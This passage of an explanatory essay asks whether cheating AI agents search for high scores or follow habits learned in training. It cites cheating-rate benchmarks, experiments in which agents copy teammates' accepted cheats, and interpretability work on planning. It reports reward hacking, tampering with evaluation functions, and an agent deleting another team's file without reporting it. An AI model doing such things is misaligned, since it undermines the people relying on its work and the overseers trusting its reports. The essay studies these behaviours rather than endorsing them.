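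A faulty reward can still affect an agent's behavior outside the situations where the reward was wrong. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A general habit of cheating could explain this even if the models did not search for the best action.

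The formula for π* also applies to training. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward while penalizing its divergence from an earlier version, and π* is the ideal result of that training. Suppose two agents face the million ordinary plans and the mistaken plan with a score of 10. One agent scores every plan and applies softmax at temperature 1. The other was trained on the same scores and draws a plan from the distribution it learned, without comparing plans. If the training worked perfectly, both agents choose the mistaken plan 0.8% of the time.

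No one could tell the two agents apart just by counting their choices. But if someone corrected the faulty score, the searching agent would almost never choose the mistaken plan again, while the trained agent would still choose it 0.8% of the time until its developers retrained it.

### What cheating rates can reveal

The same difficulty affects the evidence on current agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate, according to Faisal, was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise (the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the imprecision is far too small to explain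 the whole range.

In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Three explanations would produce the same entry in the results. The agent may have compared several deletions and picked the one that freed the most space, as a maximizer would if its score ignored other teams. It may have learned in training that deleting large files earns a reward. Or it may have wrongly predicted that nobody needed the file.

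A low rate of cheating is no easier to interpret. An agent that searches very widely will not cheat if its score gives enough weight to the rules and its predictions are right, while an agent that never compares plans may cheat constantly if training rewarded cheating. The average also depends on which scenarios are chosen. An agent that cheated in one of five runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would average 0.8%.

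The type of cheating also doesn't settle whether an agent is searching. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 frontier models on tasks with several kinds of shortcut. An agent could easily skip a verification step out of habit. Tampering with a function that affects the evaluation looks more like the result of a plan, but training can also reinforce a habit with several steps.

According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6-Sol in 12.6%. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that the researchers suspect training and alignment techniques are responsible. If cheating came mostly from agents searching for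 high scores as they worked, one might expect better planners to cheat more. The institute's finding is only weak evidence against that explanation, because developers may also have trained their more capable models harder against cheating.

Experiments that change an agent's situation are more informative, because the network stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. We therefore learn little about an agent from a single cheating rate unless we also know what the agent had seen.

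Both explanations can account for that rise. An agent that compares plans would learn from the accepted cheat that cheating works, and predict a higher score for it. An agent that imitates would copy its teammate. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled as accepted, but most also copied one labeled as rejected. Copying rejected cheats fits imitation better, since a rejection should lower the predicted score. But the agents may have expected the cheat to pass the next check, so the result doesn't rule out that they were comparing plans.

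### Evidence from inside the networks

Researchers can also look for planning in a network's activations. Some of the clearest evidence of look-ahead comes from games. *ParaScopes* (2025), a study of what a language model's activations reveal about the text to come, cites earlier work that found learned look-ahead in chess-playing networks, and a study of planning in a game about moving blocks. So training can produce look-ahead that nobody programmed. This is compatible with Turner's claim, which was only that agents need not search for the highest score.

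For language models, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about future text that researchers can detect from information that the model uses. Rhyme is a convenient test. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "cat" and the model will end the second line with "hat". Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the second rhyme word from the model's activations at the line break. But the probe's success doesn't prove that the model planned the rhyme, because "cat" already makes "hat" easy to guess.

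Activation patching is a stricter test. Researchers replace the activations at the line break with those from a run with a different ending. If the second line now leads up to that ending, the activations at the line break help determine what the model writes. *Where's the Plan?* cites evidence from 2025 of this kind of planning site at the line break in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *ParaScopes* counts research that traces the circuits behind planning in poems among the strongest evidence for planning in language models.

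Choosing a rhyme in advance is planning, but it isn't necessarily a search. The model could arrive at "hat" directly, as people often do, without comparing it with "mat" and "bat". An approximate maximizer has to consider more than one candidate and choose among them by score.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that models represent alternative continuations in artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text. The models kept some information about correct continuations that they did not use. On a path-finding problem, for example, a model's activations might still carry traces of a second valid route while it writes out the first. How far ahead the models planned depended on the task, and their predictions relied most on recent computations.

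We would expect these traces if a model compares several continuations, but they would also appear if it assigns probabilities to many continuations and samples one. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to find a quantity inside the network that ranks the alternatives by their predicted results, change it for one alternative, and see whether the model's choice changes accordingly.
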